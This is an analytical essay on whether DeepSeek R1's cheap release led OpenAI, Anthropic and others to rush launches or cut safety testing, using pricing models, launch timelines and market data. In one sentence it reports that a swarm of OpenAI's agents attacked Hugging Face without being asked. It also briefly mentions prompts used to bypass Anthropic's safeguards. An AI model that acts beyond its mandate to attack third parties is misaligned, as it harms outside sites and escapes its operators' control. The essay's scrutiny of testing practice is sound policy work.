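OpenAI goes further and argues that release is itself part of safety work. It used to think of AGI as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, experience with current models would teach little about a later, dangerous one, and the only sensible policy would be extreme caution, as when OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If so, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". On this view, releasing a model a few weeks early also lets OpenAI learn from it sooner.

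OpenAI published this statement within weeks of R1, but it didn't invent the idea to excuse its response to DeepSeek. Its earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, already held that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that gradual release better involves people in the discussion by giving them experience with the tools.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos-class model, in June 2026. Anthropic had spent months preparing safeguards, but within days of the release the American government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, citing a possible jailbreak. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Sherwood News relays a report that Amazon researchers had used specific prompts to bypass some of the restrictions. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said that other leading models might share it. Still,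 outsiders apparently found something Anthropic had missed, and Anthropic could withdraw the model, which DeepSeek could not have done with R1.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the doctrine tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a serious problem when a rival has just launched something, because shorter tests produce less evidence of danger. A company that takes missing evidence as permission to release would therefore have an incentive to test less.

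The doctrine also depends on each new model being only a little more capable than the last. Anthropic believed that Mythos was a step change in hacking ability, according to thezvi, and it responded by restricting access. The doctrine also requires early harms to be small. A developer can learn from thousands of attempted scams and improve its filters, but learning about biological weapons this way would be too dangerous. OpenAI accepts much of this, writing that future risks might become unacceptable, in which case it may limit a model to trusted users or a constrained environment.

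OpenAI's best example of learning from use, the long-running model, involved few users, close monitoring and a pause when things went wrong. Even limited use can go badly, as it did that summer when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. But starting with a few users is much safer than starting with everyone. The doctrine of learning from use can justify shorter laboratory tests if access then widens slowly. It gives much less support to a company that responds to a new competitor by cutting the tests and offering the model to millions of people at once.

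If the doctrine is working, a company's later models should have safeguards that it built in response to problems with earlier ones, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Repeated failures of the same kind would be evidence against the doctrine. So would failures that ordinary tests would have caught, because the company could have learned the same things more safely.

### Staying near the front

Anthropic's argument for keeping up with rivals starts from the needs of safety research. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need large models to show convincingly that such models are dangerous. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, likewise describes the company's safety work as largely dependent on access to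 frontier technology (the most advanced models and the means to build them). Anthropic acknowledged a trade-off from the start. It wanted to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology through its safety research, but also to avoid limiting the most careful researchers to systems far behind the best.

The argument also holds that a careful company can make its competitors more careful if it keeps its position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from hiring. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Published safety methods and risk reports are supposed to spread in a similar way. On this view, if a careful company had lost its position after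 R1 by insisting on longer tests, the whole industry might have become less careful.

This would justify faster testing only if a short delay greatly reduced a company's influence, which seems doubtful. Amodei concedes that the effect still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that racing for the lead induces others to race, while a company can set a good example from second place. Anthropic's own conduct also suggests that hurrying is unnecessary. It gave up four months with Mythos, and at the end of November 2026 it put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more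 than a few months apart. If he can accept six weeks, a developer in early 2025 could probably have accepted another two or three weeks of tests.

The argument could also justify almost any decision. Anthropic could use it to defend both keeping Claude private in 2022, when the model was ahead of public ones, and competing for the lead later. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, then did so with Claude 3 Opus without clearly acknowledging the change. If that is right, Anthropic went from staying near the frontier to leading it. The argument would be much stronger if rivals had copied Anthropic's precautions soon after it took the lead, but it fails if they mostly copied its speed.

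By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that careful companies could simply keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower gains in capability so that work on risks has time to catch up. But he also says that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The models of early 2025 were stronger than those but weaker than today's, so if he is right, cutting a few weeks from their testing did less harm than the same cut would do now, at least to research on controlling AI. The argument is less reassuring about misuse, because testing whether a model helps people make weapons protects the public from that model, even if it teaches researchers little about later ones.

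## Matching an entrant or holding course

An incumbent facing a cheap rival such as R1 can hold course, keeping its own price, schedule and safeguards while some customers leave. Yet people who fear that R1 shortened safety testing and people who think it did little harm mostly agree that incumbents had to answer it quickly. If holding course is usually more profitable than matching, a cheap rival puts less pressure on testing than Adler fears. An incumbent that does match the price may still be able to keep its safeguards.

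### When matching pays

Suppose an incumbent sells 100 units at a price of 15, and each unit costs 5 to supply. It earns 10 on each unit and 1,000 in total. An entrant offers a similar product for 8. If the incumbent matches that price and keeps all its customers, it earns 3 on each unit, or 300. If it keeps its price at 15 and loses 30% of its sales, it earns 10 on each of the remaining 70 units, or 700. Keeping the price at 15 earns more unless the incumbent loses at least 70% of its sales. At exactly 70%, both choices earn 300.

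That threshold depends on the cost of supplying each unit, c. Holding is worthwhile as long as the incumbent keeps more than (8 − c)/(15 − c) of its sales.

| Cost per unit | Profit per unit at 15 | Profit per unit at 8 | Holding wins until the incumbent loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 7 | 50% of sales |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 70% |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 88% |

Matching an entrant's price is most attractive for products that cost little to supply, because even the lower price leaves a reasonable profit. It becomes much less attractive as the entrant's price falls. Outsiders don't know what o1-preview cost to run, but suppose it was only $1 per million output tokens. Charging R1's $2.19 instead of $60 would have cut OpenAI's profit per million tokens from $59 to $1.19. Matching would therefore have paid only if OpenAI was otherwise going to lose 98% of its sales, and a partial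 cut would have made more sense.

The example leaves out new customers, who might buy at 8 but never at 15. To earn 700 at the lower price, the incumbent would have to sell 234 units, more than twice as many as before. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated how strongly the use of AI models responds to price, using records from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells software developers access to many companies' models. They found an elasticity just above one, meaning a 1% price cut increases use by slightly more than 1%. With an elasticity of exactly one, a cut from 15 to 8 raises sales to 187.5 units. Revenue stays at 1,500, costs nearly double, and profit falls to about 560, so holding the price at 15 earns more unless the incumbent would lose at least 44% of its sales.

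Demirer and colleagues call the estimate preliminary. It comes from day-to-day price differences between companies that serve the same model. Customers can easily switch between those companies, so the whole market probably responds less to price in the short run than the estimate suggests. Over several years it may respond more, as people find new uses for cheap AI.

Customers may also keep leaving. If the incumbent holds its price and loses 30% of its remaining sales every year, its yearly profit falls from 700 to 490, 343 and then 240, which is below the 300 it would earn by matching. Its total profit is still higher for the first seven years. AI companies replace their models often, so a slow loss of customers gives them time to respond with a better model instead of a cheaper one.

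### A cheaper second product

An incumbent can also keep its premium product at 15 and sell a cheaper one beside it, which in AI is usually a smaller model that costs less to run. Suppose the small model costs 3 per unit and sells for 8, and that without it the incumbent would lose 30 customers to the entrant. If the small model keeps 20 of those customers but 10 premium customars also switch to it, the incumbent earns 600 from the premium model and 150 from the small one. The total is 750, compared with 700 from holding course. If 30 premium customers switch, the total is only 650. Each customer kept from the entrant adds 5 and each premium customer who switches subtracts 5, so the small model raises profit if it keeps more customers than it takes from the premium model.

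Managers call such a product a fighting brand. *Multiproduct Quality Competition* (Johnson and Myatt, 2002) describes how IBM sold a laser printer that produced ten pages a minute. When Hewlett-Packard brought out a slower model, IBM responded with the LaserPrinter E, the same machine with software that held it to five pages a minute. Intel similarly added a weaker version of its 486 processor after AMD began competing with the older 386. Some companies instead leave the contested market, as Digital Equipment did in 1996, when competition in home computers grew and it stopped selling them to concentrate on its more expensive machines.

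Johnson and Myatt explain the difference by the kinds of customers in the market. Suppose 100 businesses would pay 15 for a product and 100 households would pay only 8. A company with a single product and no competitors sells to the businesses, because selling to one household means lowering the price for everyone, which cuts revenue from 1,500 to 808. After that drop, each further household adds 8. When an entrant starts selling to the households, the incumbent has less to protect by staying out, and it may release a cheap version too. In a market without such a separate group of customers, the incumbent does better to protect its premium price and leave low-priced sales to the entrant.

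In their model, fighting brands tend to appear when the entrant can make only low-quality products. R1 fits this poorly if quality means skill at mathematics, but better if it includes speed, support and reliability. OpenAI's current range does look like the result of a fighting-brand strategy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 prices per million output tokens for the three versions of GPT-5.6: $20 for Sol, $12 for Terra and $1.20 for Luna. The price of o1 was still $60. OpenAI had added cheaper models without ever lowering o1's price to match R1's.

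### What incumbents in other industries have done

A company that expects an entrant can also act beforehand. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, classified such moves by their effect on the rival. An investment makes an incumbent tough if it hurts the entrant, as a large new factory usually does, and soft if it helps the entrant. The entrant typically retreats from a tough incumbent when companies choose how much to produce, and fights back when they choose prices. The table shows how an incumbent should invest if it can't keep the entrant out.

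| The investment makes the incumbent | If the entrant retreats | If the entrant fights back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tough | Invest heavily (top dog) | Invest little (puppy dog) |
| Soft | Invest little (lean and hungry look) | Invest heavily (fat cat) |

An incumbent that can still keep the entrant out should be as tough as possible. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a set of teaching notes, sums up this "top dog" strategy as "Enter in a big way, so Sony will stay out."

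By the time incumbents responded to R1, DeepSeek had published its weights and nobody could keep it out. Competition was largely about price, so the right-hand column applies. In the fat cat case, a company with many loyal customers would lose a lot by cutting its price, so it holds course and keeps its price, and the entrant can compete less aggressively too. This suggests that an incumbent should have spent money on customer loyalty instead of a price war.

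The argument depends on customers being loyal. In his notes on the paper, Rasmusen (2001) points out that Fudenberg and Tirole make a crucial unstated assumption, that the entrant's advertising can't reach the incumbent's first customers. Most of OpenAI's customers must have heard the news about DeepSeek. In *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, von Ungern-Sternberg (1999) adds that the classification fails if the incumbent's investment directly changes how the rival responds. An AI developer's investment may do this, because a rival can train on the answers of a better model.

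Open weights also make restraint less useful. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) counted 16 companies serving DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft served GPT-5. One rival might relax if an incumbent holds back, but 16 hosts that are undercutting each other won't.

Economists have better data on how incumbents respond in the airline industry, where the incumbents matched the entrant. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied how the major American airlines changed their fares when Southwest, a low-cost airline, was likely to compete with them. Once Southwest served the airports at both ends of a route, the chance that it would start flying the route was 18.5% per quarter, about 70 times the chance when it served only one end. Between 1993 and 2004, Southwest threatened 704 routes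 in this way and went on to fly 533 of them.

By the time Southwest served both airports but didn't yet fly between them, the incumbents had cut their average fares on the route by 17% from two to three years earlier. The cut reached 29% after Southwest had been flying the route for a while, so more than half of it came before Southwest started. Falling costs at the airports don't explain the early cut, which was still 15% when Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for the same airlines' fares from those airports to places that Southwest didn't serve.

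The fare cuts were also narrow. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, fares from nearby O'Hare barely moved. The airlines' motive is less clear. Incumbents made no significant early cuts on 223 routes that Southwest had announced it would fly as soon as it arrived, where they could not hope to keep it out. This suggests that the early cuts on other routes were meant to deter Southwest, but the data were too limited to establish that the two groups of routes differed.

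Airlines have a stronger reason to match an entrant than AI companies do. An extra passenger on a plane that is flying anyway costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model uses chips that could serve someone else. But if AI companies also react to rivals they expect, some may have cut prices or hurried releases before R1 came out in January 2025. Comparing the weeks before and after its release would then understate the effect of competition.

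### Matching a price without matching caution

OpenAI could have halved the price of o1 in January 2025 without removing a safeguard or skipping a test, because it had already tested and released the model. A new model needs its own tests before launch, even if it is small and cheap. Publishing a model's weights calls for still more testing.

Matching an entrant's price can put pressure on safety testing by leaving less money to fund it. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, argues that developers who compete on price with similar models can't charge enough above running costs to recover what they spent on training. Testing, like training, costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a million. Suppose the incumbent in the example spends 250 on training and 50 on testing. If it holds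 its price and earns 700, it has 400 left. If it matches the entrant's price and earns 300, it has nothing left and has to review every cost. However, testing is the smaller cost, so cutting it saves little.

Some safeguards, such as DeepSeek's filter, cost money every time someone uses the model. A safeguard that costs 0.5 per unit reduces the incumbent's profit by 5% at a price of 15 and by 17% at a price of 8. Users may also dislike safeguards, and people whose harmless requests o1 refused had a reason to try R1 regardless of its price.

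The closest connection between responding to an entrant and safety testing is probably time. Suppose a new model would bring the incumbent's profit back from 700 to 1,000 a year. Three more weeks of testing would cost about 17, less than 2% of a year's profit. If a public failure would cost the company 100, those three weeks pay for themselves only if they reduce the chance of such a failure by at least 17 percentage points. The company can afford the delay, but it may still see it as a poor investment if it thinks its model is probably fine. This calculation leaves out harm to people who aren't customers.

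On the other hand, customers can't see a shorter test the way they can see a lower price, so an incumbent benefits from being less cautious only through the time and money it saves and the refusals it avoids. Some customers also pay for caution. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold liable, none of which comes with a downloaded model. An incumbent that relaxed its safeguards to compete with R1 would have weakened one of its reasons for charging more. But this protects only the kinds of safety these customers check, which mostly don't include tests for rare and severe harms. A company can also commit to tests in a written policy, although some of these policies allow it to relax its requirements if a rival goes without them.

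### Whether holding works in AI

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and that a model's weights are only one part of it. The service also includes the software that runs the model repeatedly and handles its mistakes, the tools and search systems it can use, enough chips to answer quickly, and promises about security and uptime. Customers who have connected a coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code to their own systems would have to redo much of that work with another supplier. Bruegel makes a similar point about bundling. Microsoft sells AI with its office software and Meta uses it in its advertising business, and a free model doesn't replace those products or the rest of the service Taboga describes.

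Incumbents also learn from their customers' conversations, though rivals may be able to copy much of what they learn. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi K3) and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude. The claims remain contested. Taboga doubts that such copying works well for long tasks, because mistakes accumulate. If a copied model has a 1% chance of departing from the original's behavior at each step, it departs at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks, and copying doesn't teach it how to recover. He concludes that nobody yet knows how long the incumbents' advantage will last.

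Holding course seems to have worked in mid-2025. Nagle and Yue collected price and usage data from OpenRouter from May to September. Closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, processed about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue. They cost roughly six times as much as open models on average, although the summer averages of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens differ by a factor of eight. At those summer prices, closed models earned more than six times what they would have earned by matching open models' prices, even if matching had won them every token on the site.

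The open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' scores on graduate-level science questions. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimate that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones, though the gap is not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. They can't tell whether customers stayed with closed models because of switching costs, brand, distrust of foreign models or ignorance of the alternatives. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds only a weak relationship between a model's price and its use.

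A year later, the situation had changed. Taboga estimates weekly use on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens, for all models and for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Four US developers | Their share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

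The four developers lost almost none of their share in the year after R1, then lost most of it in six months. These shares aren't directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%, which covers every closed model. A closer comparison is the investor Tunguz's estimate that closed models accounted for 31% of the tokens he could classify in mid-2026. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

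But the four developers' own volume grew nearly forty times over those eighteen months. If they had kept 64% of the market, they would have processed about 37 trillion tokens a week in July 2026 instead of 13 trillion, so in that sense they lost nearly two-thirds of their possible sales. This is close to the 70% threshold in the invented example, but with the sixfold price gap of 2025 the threshold is at least 84%, and much of the new use exists only because cheap models made it affordable. Holding course was probably still more profitable. Anthropic was still charging $50 per million tokens written for its best model that July, when Kimi K3 cost $15.

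Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of paid API use. Its data exclude chat subscriptions, so they don't measure competition between ChatGPT and DeepSeek's popular app. They also exclude large companies' direct contracts with developers, which would raise the share of closed models, and open models that people run on their own machines, which would raise the share of open ones. Nagle and Yue think the data overstate the use of open models because OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes switching easy. Tokens are also a crude measure of demand, since some hosts offer open models for free.

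Even where holding a price works, it may not relieve the pressure to release models quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that open models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, while closed models made the fewest errors. If customers pay more for the best model, an incumbent has to keep offering it, and Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter usually lost first place within a few months. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point. An incumbent that ignored DeepSeek's price could still feel it had to release its next model before another American company did.

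The same research suggests that a short delay would lose a developer fewer customers than this turnover implies. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took users from older versions of Sonnet, not from other companies' models. Even among firms that used several models, most relied on one for more than 90% of their use. Customers like these would probably wait a few more weeks for their usual supplier's next model.

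## Whether releases were brought forward

If most customers would have waited a few more weeks for their usual supplier's next model, incumbents had little to gain by hurrying after R1. But on 27 January 2025 Altman promised to hurry, and OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later. To judge whether R1 brought forward that launch or later ones, one can compare the launch date each company had planned before R1 came out with the actual one, then look for other explanations of any gap.

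Comparing planned and actual release dates can mislead. A plan that a company announced after 20 January may already include its response to R1, so only earlier plans can serve as a baseline. Companies also miss deadlines. If a developer usually launches a week late but launches on time because of a rival's success, the release has moved forward by a week, even though the planned and actual dates match. Many launches also happen in stages, so a company can give an unfinished product to a few customers early and still release it to everyone else on the original date.

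### o3-mini

OpenAI previewed o3-mini in December 2024. Altman expected to launch it by the end of January and the larger o3 "shortly after that", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3 mini*. DeepSeek had not yet released V3, let alone R1. On 17 January, three days before R1, Babu (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI had finalised a version of the model and would launch it in a couple of weeks. The main dates were these:

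| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3-mini and plans to launch it by the end of January |
| 4 January 2025 | Outsiders start trying to jailbreak a near-final version |
| 10 January | OpenAI stops taking applications from outside safety researchers |
| 17 January | Altman says o3-mini is final and due in a couple of weeks |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January | Altman says free users will get o3-mini |
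| 26 January | Altman says subscribers to ChatGPT Plus will get 100 queries a day |
| 27 January | Chipmakers' shares fall, and Altman promises to speed up some releases |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini, with 150 messages a day for Plus subscribers |

OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, two weeks after Altman's statement of 17 January. In December it had publicly planned a January launch, so it was on time. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, published a few days before the launch, used most of the same dates to argue that o3-mini was on schedule regardless of DeepSeek.

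The main evidence on the other side is a Wired report, summarized in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), that OpenAI brought forward the launch of o3-mini in response to R1. The summary doesn't include the original date or how many days OpenAI gained.

Wired could be right even though the launch matched the public plan, because OpenAI's internal date may have slipped. If Altman's "a couple of weeks" meant anything up to three weeks, the latest date he had in mind on 17 January was 7 February, and R1 brought the launch forward by a week at most. A much bigger shift is hard to believe, because Altman would have had to announce an imminent launch before R1 came out while privately planning a much later one, and he had no obvious reason to do that.

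A week could still matter to the people doing the last checks. They would have had 18 days after R1's release if the launch had been on 7 February, but they had 11 because it was on 31 January. If OpenAI chose the earlier date only on 27 January, their remaining time fell from 11 days to four.

On 4 April Altman used the same phrase about o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, saying that OpenAI would release them "probably in a couple of weeks", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini* (2025). Both came out 12 days later, on 16 April, while o3-mini had come out 14 days after his announcement. If R1 had greatly speeded up o3-mini, one might expect o3-mini to have followed its announcement sooner than o3 did. But two launches are a very small sample, and OpenAI may have been under pressure from other rivals in April.

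### How much Altman's promise shows

Altman's post of 27 January is the best-known evidence that incumbents hurried their releases. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) reproduces it in full. He called R1 impressive for its price, said that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", and ended with "we will pull up some releases". Silicon UK's *OpenAI's Altman Promises 'Much Better' Models After DeepSeek Reveal* reported this as a faster release schedule. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) covered his comments but did not mention the plan to pull up releases.

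The promise was easy for Altman to make. He already had a launch due that week, and DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's download chart. Saying that OpenAI would move faster could reassure customers and investors whether or not any release dates changed. He didn't name any releases, and he added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap, which doesn't sound like a big change of plan. BGR guessed that he was thinking of o3. If so, he didn't keep the promise, because o3 came out eleven weeks later.

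It is easier to show that OpenAI changed the terms of the launch than that it brought the launch forward. On 26 January Altman said Plus subscribers would get 100 queries a day, and on 31 January they got 150. On 23 January, after R1's release but before the market panic, he had promised free access.

OpenAI may also have added web search to o3-mini late. In its launch announcement, OpenAI told users that the model now worked with search, and called this an early prototype. In the system card it published the same day, OpenAI (2025) still said it planned to allow search, and expected the model to be safe for it, partly because of its results on jailbreak tests. OpenAI may simply have written the system card earlier. It had also let its red teamers, people who try to draw harmful answers out of a model, use browsing with the near-final version, and about a fifth of their attempts involved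 it. Search therefore had some testing, but it looks like the most hurried part of the launch.

Most of the other safety work had started before R1. The near-final version went to the Gray Swan Arena, a site where people try to jailbreak models, on 4 January. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* gave outside researchers a closing date of 10 January. OpenAI then made small improvements to the model and ran most of its own tests on the version it launched. It did not repeat the red teaming or two persuasion tests that involved people, because it judged that the earlier results still applied.

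If R1 led OpenAI to skip any testing of o3-mini, it was probably the repeat of tests that involve people, since those take the longest. But a developer with plenty of time might also decide not to repeat them after a minor update. The system card doesn't give the date OpenAI finished the launched version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether there was time to repeat them.

### Other launches of early 2025

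The same comparison gives mostly weak or negative results for the launches that people have linked to R1. The last column of the table rates the evidence that R1 brought each launch forward.

| Release | Plan before R1 | Actual date | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | By the end of January 2025 | 31 January | Moderate for a few days, weak for more than a week |
| Deep Research, for Pro subscribers | No announced date | 2 February | Weak |
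| o3 | Shortly after o3-mini | 16 April | None, because it came late |
| Gemini 2.0 | Already out | 11 December 2024 | None, because it came first |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No announced date | February 2025 | Very weak |

R1 can't have been why OpenAI started work on Deep Research, the web-searching tool that the Center for AI Safety criticised the company for releasing without a system card. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford, one of the project's research leads, traced its origin to about a year earlier, when OpenAI was having success internally with reasoning models. R1 could only have affected when and how OpenAI released the tool.

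OpenAI's release of deep research looks hurried in several ways. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a tool that ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI offered the tool only to Pro subscribers, and users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait three more days. The day after the launch, OpenAI added a note saying that it had tested the early o3 before release and rated it a medium risk. It promised to publish a system card when it widened access. *We're in Deep Research*, a critical blog post, calls this a stealth release of o3 "well before it was ready", but accepts that OpenAI does its safety testing before even a limited release.

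There are other explanations for each of these features. OpenAI said that Deep Research needed a lot of computing power, a good reason to start with a small group of customers. Dawn's *OpenAI announces new 'deep research' tool for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced the tool in Tokyo while Altman was there promoting a joint venture with the investor SoftBank. A public event with a fixed date can hurry a launch as much as a rival can. Dawn also mentions the competition from DeepSeek, but as background.

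On 2 February, OpenAI expected to open Deep Research to Plus subscribers in about a month if the tool kept passing safety checks. It opened access on 25 February, about a week early, and published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) the same day. The one-week difference is weak evidence of R1's effect, because OpenAI set the target after R1's release, and any rush caused by R1 would already have made that target earlier.

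The delay of the full version of o3 is the best evidence against a general rush, because a company rushing to answer R1 with its strongest model would hardly have let it slip by more than two months. In December, Altman had expected o3 shortly after o3-mini. The system card that OpenAI (2025) published for o3 and o4-mini is dated 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini's launch. On 4 April, Altman said that OpenAI would release the two models "after all", which implies that it had dropped the plan in the meantime.

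However, Pro subscribers had been using an early version of o3 inside Deep Research since 2 February, two days after o3-mini came out. R1 may therefore have encouraged OpenAI to give a few customers early access to part of its strongest model while the general release was delayed. This would fit with Silicon UK's report that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said DeepSeek was "on par with where we were a number of months ago". OpenAI had better models in reserve and could choose which parts to release. But Weil was speaking to reporters just after the market fall, when he had a strong incentive to make DeepSeek sound far behind.

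Google released Gemini 2.0 too early for it to be a response to R1, though R1 could have affected later versions. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper on how share prices react to AI news, dates the release to 11 December 2024, 40 days before R1's.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, according to the list of models in *Think Fast* (2026). The release may have been a response to R1, which came out 39 days before the end of that month, but developers release models so often that many launches would fall in that period by chance. The same list has later Claude models in May, August and November 2025 and February 2026, about one every three months. A company that releases a model every 91 days regardless of its rivals has a 43% chance of releasing one in any given 39-day period.

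If five developers independently followed the same schedule, on average about two of them would release something during those 39 days, and the chance that at least one would is 94%. The true figures are probably higher, because *Think Fast* lists only the models its researchers tested. A launch soon after R1 is therefore almost no evidence of a response without an earlier plan to compare it with or an inside account. The same applies to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released a few days after Kimi K3.

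### Changing the product instead of the date

A rival can also lead a company to change what it is building, which can delay a launch. Meta, for example, rushed to add reasoning to Llama 4, and Sherwood News reports that xAI also quickly announced plans to add similar reasoning to Grok 3.

It doesn't follow that either company launched earlier than it would have otherwise. Training a model to reason takes time, and so does testing the result. Unless the company postpones the launch by as much as the extra work requires, it has to spend less time on something else. For safety, this can be as bad as bringing the launch forward. Suppose a company plans eight weeks of development followed by four weeks of testing. If it adds three weeks of development and keeps the launch date, it has one week left for testing. Comparing the planned and actual launch dates would not reveal the lost testing time.

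R1 also made it easier to add reasoning to other models, because DeepSeek had published its method and weights. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that week that people could use R1's weights to turn any other sufficiently powerful base model into a reasoning model, according to Silicon UK. Some of the time companies saved after R1 may therefore have come from easier development rather than less testing. There is no direct evidence that Meta or xAI used R1 in this way.

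OpenAI's o1-preview had already given competitors a reason to develop reasoning models before DeepSeek released R1. R1 probably made the need seem more urgent, and it showed that a company could build such a model without OpenAI's resources. It's difficult to say how much later xAI or Meta would have added reasoning without R1.

### What haste cost

The clearest account of hurried work at OpenAI is about o1, which the company launched before R1 existed. SiliconANGLE, again relying on Wired's report, says that OpenAI ran o1 on software not designed for commercial use and gave up some "experimental rigor" to move faster. OpenAI tried to merge this software with a second, more reliable set, but employees reportedly felt that the company never fully finished merging them.

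This account weakens the case against R1 in particular, because OpenAI was already cutting corners four months earlier. It doesn't weaken Adler's general argument that competition makes companies hurry, since OpenAI had American rivals in 2024. It also suggests that OpenAI's schedule may have had little slack left in January 2025. A company already working as fast as it can may promise to speed up and still launch on about the same day. If it does save a few more days, it is more likely to do so by skipping something important.

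Meta seems to have suffered the most from rushing. After the launch of Llama 4, which Sherwood News calls bungled, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, staked the company's future in AI on a new team. But haste may not have caused the failure, because Meta's executives were worried about Llama 4 before the rush began. The model may already have been weak, and a slower launch might have improved it or only delayed the disappointment. The reported damage was to the model's quality and Meta's standing, and Sherwood News doesn't mention any safety test that Meta skipped.

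The Deep Research release mainly reduced what outsiders could check. Pro subscribers used the tool for 23 days before OpenAI published its system card. OpenAI says it carried out its safety tests before the launch and added new safeguards for the risks of browsing the web. But during those 23 days, outside researchers had only a short note to rely on. They could pay to try the tool, but they couldn't see which dangerous abilities OpenAI had tested for or how close the model had come to the company's limits.

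## Price cuts, free access and visible reasoning

Before OpenAI launched o3-mini, free ChatGPT users had no reasoning model. OpenAI gave them the new model on launch day, cut the API price of its small reasoning models by almost two-thirds and, about a week later, began showing users more of how the model reached its answers. DeepSeek was not the only cause of these changes, because AI prices had been falling fast for nearly two years before R1.

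### Free reasoning models

DeepSeek let anyone chat with R1 for free. Three days after R1 came out, Altman promised o3-mini to free ChatGPT users as well. Latent.Space's *Why o3-mini had to be free* (2025), an article for AI engineers, called the free access a surprise, though people had expected the model itself, and argued that R1 and Google had put OpenAI under heavy price pressure.

OpenAI apparently did not mention free access until after R1 came out, which suggests that R1 influenced the decision to offer it. But Google was already offering a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, at no charge, so OpenAI also faced a free American competitor.

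OpenAI kept some reasons to pay by giving Plus subscribers three times as many daily messages as they'd had with the older o1-mini, and by letting all paying users choose a setting that made the model reason for longer. In this respect free o3-mini resembled a fighting brand, since it competed with R1 without replacing the paid product.

On 29 January Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made Think Deeper free to all users of the Copilot assistant, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot just gave you ChatGPT’s second best reasoning model for free* (2025). Think Deeper runs on o1, so Copilot's free users got OpenAI's large reasoning model two days before ChatGPT's free users got a small one. Microsoft at first limited how much Copilot's free users could use it, then announced unlimited use on 25 February in *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* (2025).

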